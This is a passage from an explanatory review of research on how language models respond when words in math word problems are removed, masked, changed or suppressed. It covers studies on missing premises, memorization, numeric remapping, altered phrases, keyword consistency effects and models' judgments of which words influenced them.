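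Newcomb and Kalita ran the search on one fifth of MAWPS, the test portion of a single split, and counted only problems that the solver initially got right. Problems had lost an average of 62.3% of their words when the solver's answer first went wrong, and the median was 68.1%. In one case, the solver still produced the correct equation, with 99% confidence, from the fragment "his number0 each his number1 many".

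They caution that the solver was almost certain of nearly every answer, including wrong ones, which makes the results less credible. In Emily's problem, its confidence stayed above 0.99999 for the first eleven removals, so differences in the sixth decimal place determined which word was removed next. The order of removal is therefore a poor ranking of the words by importance. The fragments are better evidence, because the solver did produce correct equations from them, regardless of the order in which words were removed.

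### Masked arithmetic with GPT-4o

Unlike the early solvers, which always produced an equation, a large language model can reply that it doesn't have enough information, and it applies general knowledge to whatever text is left. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Sato and Matsuzaki (2025) tested how much masking GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini could handle. Their MskCal task asks the model to work out how a manufacturer's recall of a scooter affects sales. They replaced a share of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with codes such as "#m010", and ran each setting ten times. An answer counted as a success if it was within about 32% of the true value.

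When the calculation steps stayed readable, GPT-4o did well up to 60% masking. At that level it gave no answer 8% of the time, but all the answers it gave were successes. GPT-4o-mini fell from 96% at 20% masking to 57.5% at 60%. At 80% neither model answered at all because the masking had reached the instructions, so that result is little evidence about their arithmetic.

GPT-4o's success at 60% also doesn't show that it could solve the problems without the meaning of the masked words. A glossary gave each code's part of speech and usually a hint of its meaning, for example "Transportation, Vehicle". The numbers and formulas such as P = E / (B + C) stayed visible, so a model could complete most of the solution by matching letters to numbers and carrying out the formulas.

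Sato and Matsuzaki also masked words in AQuA-RAT, a public set of word problems with five answer options each. Both models scored above the 20% expected from random guessing even when every eligible word in the question was masked. The numbers and options were still visible too, and the models may have seen the original problems in training.

### Removing a fact the answer needs

Missing-premise tests remove information that no formula or glossary can supply. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* tested models on 582 GSM8K problems with one number removed, after people had discarded those that could still be solved without it. GPT-4o judged how often each model pointed out that information was missing.

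| Model | Abstained on incomplete problems | Mean response length, incomplete | Mean response length, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 tokens | 212 tokens |
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5% | 103 tokens | 156 tokens |
| o1 | 55.7% | 838 tokens | 348 tokens |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1,516 tokens | 384 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 tokens | 1,226 tokens |

The reasoning models (the last three rows) wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing. The extra writing didn't help DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini abstain, though o1 abstained slightly more often than any other model in the table. DeepSeek-R1 wrote "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" an average of about 45 times per response when the problem was incomplete and about four times when it was complete.

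These models' responses usually indicated that something was wrong with the problem. In 95.5% of its responses, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem was solvable, on average at about the second step of its working, but it abstained in only 16.5%. The abstention rates don't show how often a model repeated the answer to the original problem, because a wrong guess and the original answer both count as failures to abstain.

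A year later, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured separately how often models noticed that information was missing and how often they abstained from answering. The models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information, though they answered most complete questions correctly. Training that rewarded abstention raised Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's rate from 21.1% to 63.6%, but the trained model noticed the missing information in 77.8% of cases. Assuming it abstained only when it had noticed, it still answered about 18% of the questions it had recognized as incomplete. Gu and colleagues nearly closed this gap between noticing and abstaining by training models to declare whether a question was answerable before starting to solve it.

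People don't seem to have this difficulty. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) gave participants common-sense questions and GSM8K problems, some of the latter with one variable removed. The 83 participants whose data they analyzed were better at recognizing solvable math problems than unsolvable ones. But they recognized unanswerable questions at rates well above chance, and spent no more time on them than on answerable ones.

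The reasoning models in the same study, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, abstained less reliably than people, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. They reached the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going. Versions of the same models without reasoning training were better at abstaining than at answering, so Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the weakness to that training. It usually rewards a correct final answer, which may teach a model that every problem has one. The comparison combines math with other kinds of question and covers only fairly small models, so leading models may behave differently.

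### Three explanations for an answer that survives

If a model still gives the original answer after a needed word is removed, it may have used a shortcut, inferred the missing information, or remembered the problem.

A shortcut is a rule that happens to give the right answer without the missing word. Multiplying whenever a problem contains "every", as one solver did, is a shortcut, and so is adding the two numbers in Emma's problem.

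A model makes an inference when it fills the gap using the rest of the text and general knowledge. For example, if the "8" is removed from "A spider has 8 legs. How many legs do 3 spiders have?", a model can still correctly answer 24. The hand check in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* should remove most such cases. An inference can also be a reasonable guess. After reading that Jack had 8 pens and gave 3 away, many people would expect a question about how many he has left. Patel and colleagues' solvers may therefore have answered some problems correctly without the question because the question was predictable, though a network that has learned which question usually follows a story is also close to using a shortcut.

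A model that has memorized a problem can fill in the missing information from training. Testers can check for this by changing a number elsewhere in the problem, but that doesn't catch every kind of memorization. Suppose Emma's problem was in the training data, and a tester changes the "12" to "20" and removes the "6". A model that memorized only the final answer outputs 18. A model that memorized the size of the gift computes 20 − 6 + 12 = 26, which looks like fresh reasoning but uses the removed 6.

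The explanations predict different results on new problems:

| Explanation | New problem with the same kind of gap | Edit that should stop the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Still right if the rule fits | Change the story so that the rule gives a wrong answer |
| Inference | Still right if the text or general knowledge fills the gap | Remove the clue, for example by replacing the spider with an invented animal |
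| Memory | Right only by chance | Use a problem written after the model's training |

### Testing for memory

A tester can also check for memorization directly by showing a model part of a published problem and asking for the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) truncated problems from several public math benchmarks and had open-weight models continue them. They measured how often a model reproduced the missing text exactly and how often its continuation contained the correct answer to the full problem.

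One problem from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only that opening, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and solved it correctly. It couldn't have inferred the rest, since nothing in the opening suggests 2²⁴. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question and answered that one.

When the models saw the first 60% of each problem, the results were:

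| Model and problem set | Reproduced the rest exactly | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 1.0% |

LiveMathBench serves as the control because its problems came out after the Qwen2.5 models. The math model could not complete or answer these problems from a fragment. If it had been using mathematical skill to fill the gaps, it should have managed some of them too. The same model completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, but none from the 2025 competition.

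The length of the fragment also matters. When Llama3.1-8B was given the first 80% of each LiveMathBench problem, it completed 5% of the problems exactly, presumably because the last few words of a math question are often predictable. A few exact completions are therefore weak evidence of memorization unless the tester compares them with completions of new problems.

Wu and colleagues tested mostly competition problems, so their figures don't show how much of GSM8K these models have memorized. Memorization also varied by dataset, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the problems in MinervaMath, even though that dataset was public too.

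Masking a single word is a less reliable test. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) blanked out one long word in each of 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Six models restored the exact word 47.4% of the time on average. Reddy M and Karmakar compare this with a chance rate of about 0.002%, which assumes a guess from the whole vocabulary. But the rest of the sentence rules out most of the vocabulary, so the models may have inferred many of the words from context. In their other task, which was harder to solve by inference, Reddy M and Karmakar hid a wrong answer option and asked for its original wording. The models reproduced it exactly 14.2% of the time.

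For word problems, blanking out a number is a better test of memorization than blanking out a word. In "Emma has 12 apples. She gives _ to Ben", any number from 0 to 12 fits. If a model fills such blanks with the published number much more often in old problems than in new ones of the same style, it has probably seen the old ones. A tester who finds this should discount correct answers the model gives to those problems when a needed word is missing.

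## Do models follow the single words that should decide the answer?

When a tester deletes a needed word, the model can often fill the gap by inference or from memory. Replacing the word instead keeps the problem complete and gives it a new correct answer, so the result is easier to interpret. Much of the evidence on whether models follow particular words therefore comes from edits that change the problem's meaning.

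### Four kinds of deciding words

This short problem contains four kinds of words that can change the answer:

"Mia has 4 boxes with 10 pencils each. Of these pencils, 6 are not red. How many red pencils does she have?"

The answer is 4 × 10 − 6 = 34. The table shows what happens after one edit of each kind.

| Kind of word | Edit | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "10" becomes "12" | 4 × 12 − 6 = 42 |
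| Relational word | "each" becomes "altogether" | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Negation | "not" removed | 6, which the text now states |
| Word that says what the question asks for | "red" removed from the question | 4 × 10 = 40 |

Replacing a quantity changes only a number in the equation, while the other three edits change the equation itself. For example, once "each" becomes "altogether", the number of boxes no longer affects the answer. Words such as "twice" and "half" belong to both groups, since they express a relation and contain a number. Changing "half as many" to "a fifth as many" changes only the divisor, while changing it to "5 fewer" turns the division into a subtraction.

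Two edits can also cancel out. If the tester removes "not" and also changes the question to ask how many pencils are not red, the answer is 40 − 6 = 34 again, so a model that missed both changes would still be right. Changing one word at a time is safer.

### Changing only the numbers

A model that gets the equation from the text should cope with new numbers. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated this test:

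1. A language model writes a formula for the problem, and a program checks that it gives the published answer.
2. The model chooses new numbers that suit the story, and the program calculates the new answer from the formula.
3. The model lists the phrases that have to change, and the program changes only those.

In Natalia's problem, 48 friends become 30 and "half as many" becomes "a fifth as many", so the answer changes from 48 + 48/2 = 72 to 30 + 30/5 = 36. The third step is the hardest because a text may mention the same quantity twice. One problem mentions twice that some chairs hold two people each, so changing only the first mention would make the text contradictory. After a final check, 732 of 1,885 GSM8K problems remained. More than 90% remained in MAWPS and in MultiArith, another set of elementary problems, whose wording is shorter and more regular.

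| Model | GSM8K, original numbers | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, new numbers | MultiArith, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.35% | 74.18% | 98.25% | 98.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 82.95% | 80.60% | 96.62% | 98.25% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.25% | 87.84% | 98.81% | 100.00% |

The first GSM8K column covers 2,000 original problems, and the second covers the 732 altered problems, all made from originals that GPT-OSS had solved. Because the two sets differ, Barker and colleagues measure each model's drop from 100%, which is 12.16 points for GPT-OSS, 19.40 for DeepSeek-R1 and 25.82 for Gemma4.

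Much of the drop for Gemma4 and DeepSeek-R1 may consist of problems they couldn't solve with the old numbers either, because these figures don't compare the two models with their own results on the originals. Gemma4 solved only 1,627 of the 2,000 originals, so it must have failed at least 258 of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved, or about 14%. For DeepSeek-R1 the minimum is 226, or 12%. The figure for GPT-OSS is a fairer comparison, but it may also be too high, because the problems a model got right include some it solved by luck.

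Barker and colleagues suggest that GSM8K problems were affected most because their texts are longer and more varied. They also warn that some apparent failures may come from answers that were too long or badly formatted for the software to read. Their test also counts every wrong number as a failure, even if the model interpreted the problem correctly but multiplied incorrectly.

### A wrong equation or a wrong calculation

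In one GSM8K problem, Judy teaches 5 dance classes every day on the weekdays and 8 on Saturday. Each class has 15 students, who pay $15 each, so she makes (5 × 5 + 8) × 15 × 15 = $7,425 in a week. A model that writes (5 + 8) × 15 × 15 = $2,925 seems to have missed "every day", while one that writes the right expression but works it out as $7,325 has read the problem correctly and miscalculated.

Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, developed a way to separate these errors automatically. When a model's answer is wrong, GPT-4o translates the model's working into a short computer program, and the tester runs it. The computer makes no arithmetic mistakes, so if the program gives the right answer, the model's equation was right but it miscalculated or miscopied a long number. If the program's answer is also wrong, they count the error as logical.

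GPT-4o receives the problem's numbers but not its text because, when given the full text, it tended to correct the faulty reasoning it was supposed to translate. In a hand check of 200 responses, the method classified 197 correctly.

They applied it to GSM-Ranges, a tool that puts new numbers into 100 GSM8K problems at six levels. The lowest level keeps the number of digits the same, and the highest uses numbers between 1 million and 10 million. In one problem at the highest level, Judy teaches 3,124,213 classes every weekday, which is unrealistic but needs the same equation as the original. Each level has 5,000 problems, with 50 versions of each original.

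Large numbers cause more calculation errors, but they also led most of the nine models to make more logical errors. From the smallest to the largest numbers, the logical error rate rose by 14 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, 10 for WizardMath 7B and about 4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o showed almost no increase. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that the weaker models had seen few word problems with such large numbers in training.

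Some models wrote worse equations when the numbers grew, even though the words stayed the same. A wrong equation therefore shows that the model failed to turn the text into the right calculation, but not whether it missed a word, or which one. *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025) uses finer categories, with separate labels for miscalculations, misapplied formulas, and equations set up wrongly because the model misread the conditions.

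Shrestha and colleagues also compared the original problems with the lowest level, where the new numbers are about the same size as the originals. With the new numbers, the logical error rate was 6 points higher for Gemma 2 2B and 4 points higher for Mistral 7B, possibly because the original problems were in their training data. The rate differed by about 1 point for Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o, and it was 2 points lower with the new numbers for two other models. There were 100 original problems, so one point is a single problem and the smaller differences mean little.

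### Changing one phrase

Changing a relation is a stricter test than changing a number, because the old equation no longer works. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language test set built around such changes. People collected well-known puzzles and children's problems that leading models could already solve, then changed as few words as possible to make each problem need a completely different solution. They excluded changes to numbers alone, on the grounds that models handle those well.

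In one pair, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after 300/130, or about 2.3 hours. In the changed version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

Another example depends on a single verb. A boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water travels downstream from A to B for 8 hours in a 3 km/h current. It covers 18 × 8 = 144 km, and the return trip at 12 km/h takes 12 hours. If the boat spends those 8 hours "drifting" instead, only the current moves it, so it covers 3 × 8 = 24 km and needs 2 hours to return. OpenAI's o1 still added the boat's own speed and answered 12 hours. It made the same mistake with "floating", but its response reflected the difference when the problem used both words together.

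RoR-Bench has 158 pairs of text problems. Each model answered every problem five times, and GPT-4o judged the answers against the correct ones. The judging prompt had to emphasize that the official answer was right, because otherwise GPT-4o found fault with the changed problem instead of the model's solution.

| Model | Original problems | Changed problems | Changed problems, told to read literally |
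|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 21.3% | 27.9% |

Across all the models, scores fell by an average of 52 percentage points. The reasoning models did better than most others on the original problems but had little or no advantage on the changed ones.

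A model might reasonably treat an odd phrase as a typing error and answer the question the user probably meant. To test this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal meaning. This raised scores on the changed problems by only about 5 points on average, so typo correction seems to explain a small part of the fall. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, in part because its answers began to dispute the meaning of ordinary words, such as "fair" in a question about a fair game.

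Models did especially badly on the 32 changed problems that have no solution. o1 got 13.8% of them right and DeepSeek-R1 got 3.1%, a difficulty similar to the one they have with missing premises. These problems don't account for the whole result, because o1's score on the changed problems would still be only about 34% without them.

The 52-point fall does not measure performance on ordinary arithmetic, because only 57 of the 158 pairs are arithmetic problems and many of the rest are logic or optimization puzzles. The originals are also famous puzzles, chosen because models do well on them, so a model is especially likely to treat a changed puzzle as the usual version. Models may follow a changed word much more easily in an unfamiliar problem about apples. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table.

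### How often the original answer comes back

A model that answers 12 hours to the drifting problem has given the answer to the original problem. But a low score on changed problems doesn't show how often that happens, since a model can also go wrong in new ways. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) counted how often models gave the original answer to changed versions of harder problems. They took 279 of the most difficult problems from MATH, a set based on American high school competitions, and wrote a simple and a hard version of each. Both versions change little of the text and have a different correct answer from the original. The original method still works for the simple version, which usually has new numbers, but not for the hard version.

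The simple changes made little difference to the strongest models. o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. Every model was tested on the same 279 problems, which were not selected because one model had solved them. These comparisons are therefore better evidence of the effect of new numbers than the drops from 100% in the GSM8K test, although they involve different models and a different kind of problem. The abstract gives o1-mini's loss as 16.49 points, measured from the simple versions to the hard ones. Measured from the originals, it is 15.78 points.

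The model may have lost accuracy because it failed to detect the change, or because it detected the change but couldn't solve the new problem. Huang and colleagues designed the hard versions to need more advanced skills, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also points out that these changes make the problems more complex. The drop in accuracy doesn't show which cause is responsible, so the wrong answers are more informative.

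For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the errors on the hard versions matched the answer to the original problem. The exceptions were o1-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, all fairly strong models. This count misses errors where a model applies the old method to the new problem and gets a third answer, so Huang and colleagues also read 20 wrong solutions each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors (eight solutions) and 25% of Claude's (five) to memorized methods or assumptions, but these samples are too small for a precise estimate.

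In one example, the answer depends on the word that specifies which values to find. The original problem is to find "all integer values" of *n* that satisfy an equation. The hard version changes the equation and requires only the smallest value, which is 10. In 5 of 20 runs, o1-mini correctly worked out that both 10 and 13 satisfy the new equation, but it gave both as its answer, as the original wording required.

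In another problem, three of ten people around a table are chosen at random, and the solver has to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats, which is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then sit in the middle, which is true of one third of the possible orders, so the answer falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly in half of 20 runs. In about three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as "all three sit together" and answered 1/12.

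Huang and colleagues also showed the models the original problem and its solution before the hard version. This corrected some errors but caused many new ones, and most models had a net gain of less than 5 points.

### When a keyword suggests the wrong operation

A model can respond to a relational word and still use it wrongly. Suppose Tom has 8 marbles, 3 more than Ann, and the question asks how many Ann has. The answer is 8 − 3 = 5, but a solver that adds whenever it sees "more" answers 11.

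Researchers who study how people solve word problems expose this shortcut by stating the same fact in two ways:

- Consistent: "Ann has 3 fewer marbles than Tom." The word "fewer" suggests subtraction, which is correct.
- Inconsistent: "Tom has 3 more marbles than Ann." The word "more" suggests addition, which is wrong here.

Both children and adults find the inconsistent version harder, which is called the consistency effect. Lewis and Mayer (1987) proposed that readers first turn the inconsistent statement into the consistent form, and that this extra step causes errors. Hegarty, Mayer and Monk (1995) found that unsuccessful solvers often calculate directly from the numbers and keywords, while successful ones are more likely to build a mental model of the situation first.

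Opedal and colleagues (2024) summarized this research in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* and ran the same comparison on language models. They generated 500 new pairs of problems, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. In one problem, Avery has 15 desks and buys 18, and Natalie has 16 fewer than Avery, so Natalie has 33 − 16 = 17. In the inconsistent version, the comparison would be that Avery has 16 more desks than Natalie. A solver that follows the keyword "more" would then answer 33 + 16 = 49.

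The two versions need the same calculation, so calculation errors should be about equally common in both. Any difference in accuracy must come from the wording. The table shows results for models that wrote out their working.

| Model | Consistent wording | Inconsistent wording |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 13B Chat | 67.0% | 28.6% |
| LLaMA2 70B Chat | 82.8% | 61.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 85.4% | 71.6% |
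| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.2% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.4% | 72.4% |

Across 23 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy was always lower with the inconsistent wording, and the difference was statistically significant in 20. More capable models didn't always lose less accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo lost 18 points, while GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1.4, which was not significant.

For most models, the gap was larger when they wrote out their working than when they answered immediately. When they answered immediately, most models solved fewer than a quarter of even the consistent problems, which left little accuracy to lose. The larger gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that writing out their working made them rely more on keywords.

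Opedal and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the calculation by comparing sums that require carrying a digit with sums that don't. This difference affects children's performance, but it had a significant effect on the models in only one of 23 tests. How a problem expressed a relation therefore affected these models much more than whether its arithmetic involved a carry.

The researchers think the most likely cause is the training data. In a sample from three public sets of word problems, they found 15 consistent comparisons and only 3 inconsistent ones. The sample is small, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models trained on. But GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar preference when it corrected the grammar of the test problems, sometimes rewriting an inconsistent statement as a consistent one. The researchers had to filter out those changes.

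These models are several generations old, so the gap may be very different in current ones. The accuracy figures also don't show how many wrong answers came from following the keyword. A tester can check this by counting how often a model gives the answer the keyword suggests, such as 49 desks for Natalie, and comparing that count with the number of other errors.

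## Can a word that should not matter change the answer?

Removing "now" from Emma's problem should not change the answer of 18, because the calculation doesn't use the word. A model can respond correctly to "twice" and "half" and still fail this test. Two studies from 2026 found that deleting or suppressing one seemingly incidental word can have a large effect. One tested a commercial model on probability questions, and the other small open-weight models on GSM8K and other benchmarks. Both attribute the effect to reliance on irrelevant text, but their data also fit other explanations.

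### A probability question with a yes-or-no answer

In 2023, Jin and colleagues released CLADDER, a program that generates questions about cause and effect from templates and calculates the correct answers. A typical question states which events influence others, gives probabilities and asks for a yes-or-no answer. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used the program to produce 9,866 new questions of ten types and examined what a high score on them shows.

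The type closest to an arithmetic word problem is the "marginal" query, which asks how likely an event is overall. In an example that *QUITE* (2024) reprints, a husband sets an alarm 3% of the time. The alarm rings 22% of the time when he sets it and 74% of the time when he doesn't, and the question is whether ringing is more likely than silence. A solver weights each case by how often it occurs:

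P(ringing) = 0.03 × 0.22 + 0.97 × 0.74 = 0.7244

Ringing is more likely, so the answer is yes. All three numbers go into the calculation. If the husband set the alarm 60% of the time, for example, the result would be 0.428 and the answer would be no. The word "more" also matters, because changing it to "less" reverses the answer. Most of the story doesn't affect the answer, since the same calculation works for any pair of events.

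### Deleting one token from the question

Clarke and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on each complete marginal query 100 times to measure its accuracy. For the leave-one-out test, they removed one token at a time and ran each shortened query another 100 times, so a query of 60 tokens takes 6,100 runs in total.

GPT-5.2 answered one query correctly every time, but removing "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about 0%. The deletion doesn't affect the calculation, and most people would read the remaining "-working" as a typing error. A second query was almost the same apart from the names of the events, but GPT-5.2 answered it correctly only 8% of the time. Removing any of several tokens raised that to nearly 100%.

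Accuracy on the first yes-or-no question was near 0% after the edit because GPT-5.2 switched from one answer to the other almost without exception. If the edit had merely confused the model, it would have guessed and been right about half the time. On the second query, the model was consistently wrong before the edit, so any edit that reversed its answer would raise its accuracy, even if it didn't understand the shortened text any better. With 100 runs of each version, random variation can't explain swings this large.

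GPT-5.2 probably answered these queries without reasoning first. The token results list the model only as "gpt-5.2", which in the paper's accuracy table means the model without reasoning. That version scored 74.9% on marginal queries, while the version with medium reasoning, listed in a separate row, scored 99.1%. With accuracy that high, a query answered correctly only 8% of the time would be very unusual, which also suggests that reasoning was off. The extreme sensitivity to "hard" is therefore evidence about answers given without reasoning. A model that writes out 0.03 × 0.22 + 0.97 × 0.74 may be much less sensitive to the word.

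A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how far the model's estimate moved. If the deletion moves GPT-5.2's probability estimate from slightly above 50% to slightly below, the answer reverses. Asking for the probability would show whether the deletion had a small effect near 50% or a large one.

The two queries don't show how often this happens. Clarke and colleagues give no rule for choosing the examples in their main text. An appendix shows a random sample of 25 marginal queries in the same kind of color-coded chart, but doesn't give the number that had a token whose removal reversed the answer.

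### Deleting the facts the question needs

Removing larger parts of a problem had a smaller effect. Clarke and colleagues removed the background conditions, the description of which event influences which (the causal graph), or both, and five leading models lost 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers removed the first probability, the second, or all of them, the models did worse but still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

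The first result is less surprising for some types of query than for others. The alarm question can be answered from its three probabilities alone, whichever event causes the other, so a perfect solver doesn't need the graph. The graph matters when a question asks whether changing one thing would make an outcome more likely, because a third factor could cause both.

A perfect solver could also score somewhat above 50% with a probability missing. Suppose the alarm rang 62% of the time when the husband set it and 74% when he didn't. Ringing would then be more likely than silence however often he set it, so the solver wouldn't need to know how often he did. In other queries, the graph shows that one event can't affect the other, so the solver needs no numbers at all. These cases make 50% too low a baseline, though they may account for only part of the 11 to 21 points.

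Clarke and colleagues attribute the models' success to patterns that the generator repeats. A solver can answer many questions about interventions by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even when the text gives up to seven probabilities. For one type of question, the answer depends only on whether the question asks if one event affects another or if it does not.

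To find out how far such patterns go, they trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on features such as the length of the query, a few of the probabilities and the presence of phrases like "more likely". It scored 87% overall and 94% on marginal queries. The 94% is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a query like the one about the alarm contains only three probabilities and the forest received all of them, so it may have learned to approximate the correct formula. The result still shows that a program can do well on these queries without reading the story.

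Four open-weight models initially scored 52% to 64% on the whole set. They all exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 public CLADDER examples, and 94% after training on 16,000. Newer commercial models may have seen the same examples, which have been public since 2023. New questions don't remove this advantage, because they come from the same templates.

If models had learned general causal reasoning, they should also do well on CounterBench, a separate set of causal questions with a similar design. The commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that success on CLADDER doesn't carry over. But the models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.6 Sol, some with reasoning turned on, and their abilities normally differ greatly. Since they all scored at chance, the benchmark's answers and prompts are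 worth checking as well.

The single-token test shows that GPT-5.2's answer to at least one arithmetic question depended on a token that the calculation doesn't use. Reliance on templates would explain why a small change like "-working" matters more than a missing fact, but the test doesn't establish that explanation, because a rough estimate near the borderline could produce the same reversal.

### Asking a model which words influenced it

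Jiang and colleagues looked for incidental words that influence the chain of thought in two Qwen-3.5 models and two Gemma-3 models. They call a word a pivot word if removing it changes the model's most probable next token.

In Jiang and colleagues' main example, Qwen-3.5-4B answers a question from TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Its most probable next token is "complete", at 14.4%. When they remove an "and" 17 words earlier, "complete" falls to 8.5% and "significant" becomes the most probable, at 12.1%. The probability was spread across many possible continuations, none of them likely, and a different adjective at this point need not lead to a different final answer.

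They then tested whether the models could recognize these effects. For each pivot word, they showed the same model the problem, its reasoning up to that point and the next word, and asked whether deleting the pivot word would change the next word. The measurement had already shown that it would, so "no" was always wrong. The Qwen models answered "no" for 31.3% to 79.7% of pivot words, depending on the model and dataset, and the Gemma models for 10.7% to 46.4%. On GSM8K, the larger model of each family was wrong more often than the smaller one.

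These rates don't measure how well a model can predict its own behavior, because every word in the test was influential. A model that always answered yes would score perfectly even if it couldn't predict its own behavior. To rule this out, a tester also has to ask about words whose removal changed nothing. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) corrects for this by comparing each model with a rule that always gives the most common answer. If only 5% of edits change a model's answer, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time, so the paper gives credit only for doing better than that.

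Jiang and colleagues also asked about words in the prompt whose removal made the whole response noticeably more or less probable, by at least 0.1 nats per token. On GSM8K, the models called these words incidental at the following rates:

| Model | Words tested | Judged incidental |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 293 | 30.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 174 | 38.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 102 | 14.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 158 | 10.1% |

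With a stricter cutoff of 0.3 nats, the rate fell to 17.9% for Qwen-3.5-4B and rose to 43.5% for Qwen-3.5-9B. Only three words remained for the two Gemma models combined, and the models classified all three as necessary.

For whole responses, the mismatch that Jiang and colleagues call a contradiction need not be one, because the question and the score concern different things. They ask the model whether the response uses the word's value, quantity or specific meaning to reach its result. The score also rises when deleting the word changes only how the response is phrased, so a model can correctly answer that "the" contributes nothing to the result even when its score is high.

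The prompt also favors that answer. It says that numbers are almost always necessary and that common words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler, and its examples follow the same rule. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and did not try a neutral version. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, includes such a check. The researchers ask a model whether input they withheld would change its answer, using five wordings of the question, including one that does not hint at the expected reply.

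Other judges gave similar verdicts on the GSM8K pivot words. Each model had moderate to substantial agreement with GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 to 0.66 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a separate check, three of the researchers rated 150 pivot words that Qwen-3.5-4B had called irrelevant, and they judged 87% superfluous to the reasoning step, though each word received only one rating. These results support the claim that many pivot words are incidental. They also suggest that the models judged relevance from the text, as an outsider would, rather than reporting how they had produced it.

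### Suppressing one word and answering again

If an incidental word is causing a model's errors, reducing that word's influence should make the model more accurate. To test this, Jiang and colleagues ranked the words in each prompt by influence and went down the list until the model classified one as inert, their term for a word the response doesn't depend on. They set that word's stored keys and values to zero and had the model answer again. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing the word.

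| Word suppressed | Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | Gemma-3-12B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 86.5% |
| Most influential | 44.2% | 67.9% |
| Most influential judged necessary | 71.7% | 82.0% |
| Random candidate | 73.5% | 84.2% |
| Most influential judged inert | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| Random other word judged inert | 75.6% | 87.0% |
| Least influential judged inert | 74.5% | 86.1% |

For Qwen-3.5-4B, the method raised accuracy by 8.9 points, to 81.2%, while suppressing the most influential word regardless of the model's judgment lowered it by 28.1 points, to 44.2%. Jiang and colleagues think this word was often a number the problem needed. They attribute the difference between the two results mainly to the model's ability to recognize which influential words are inert.

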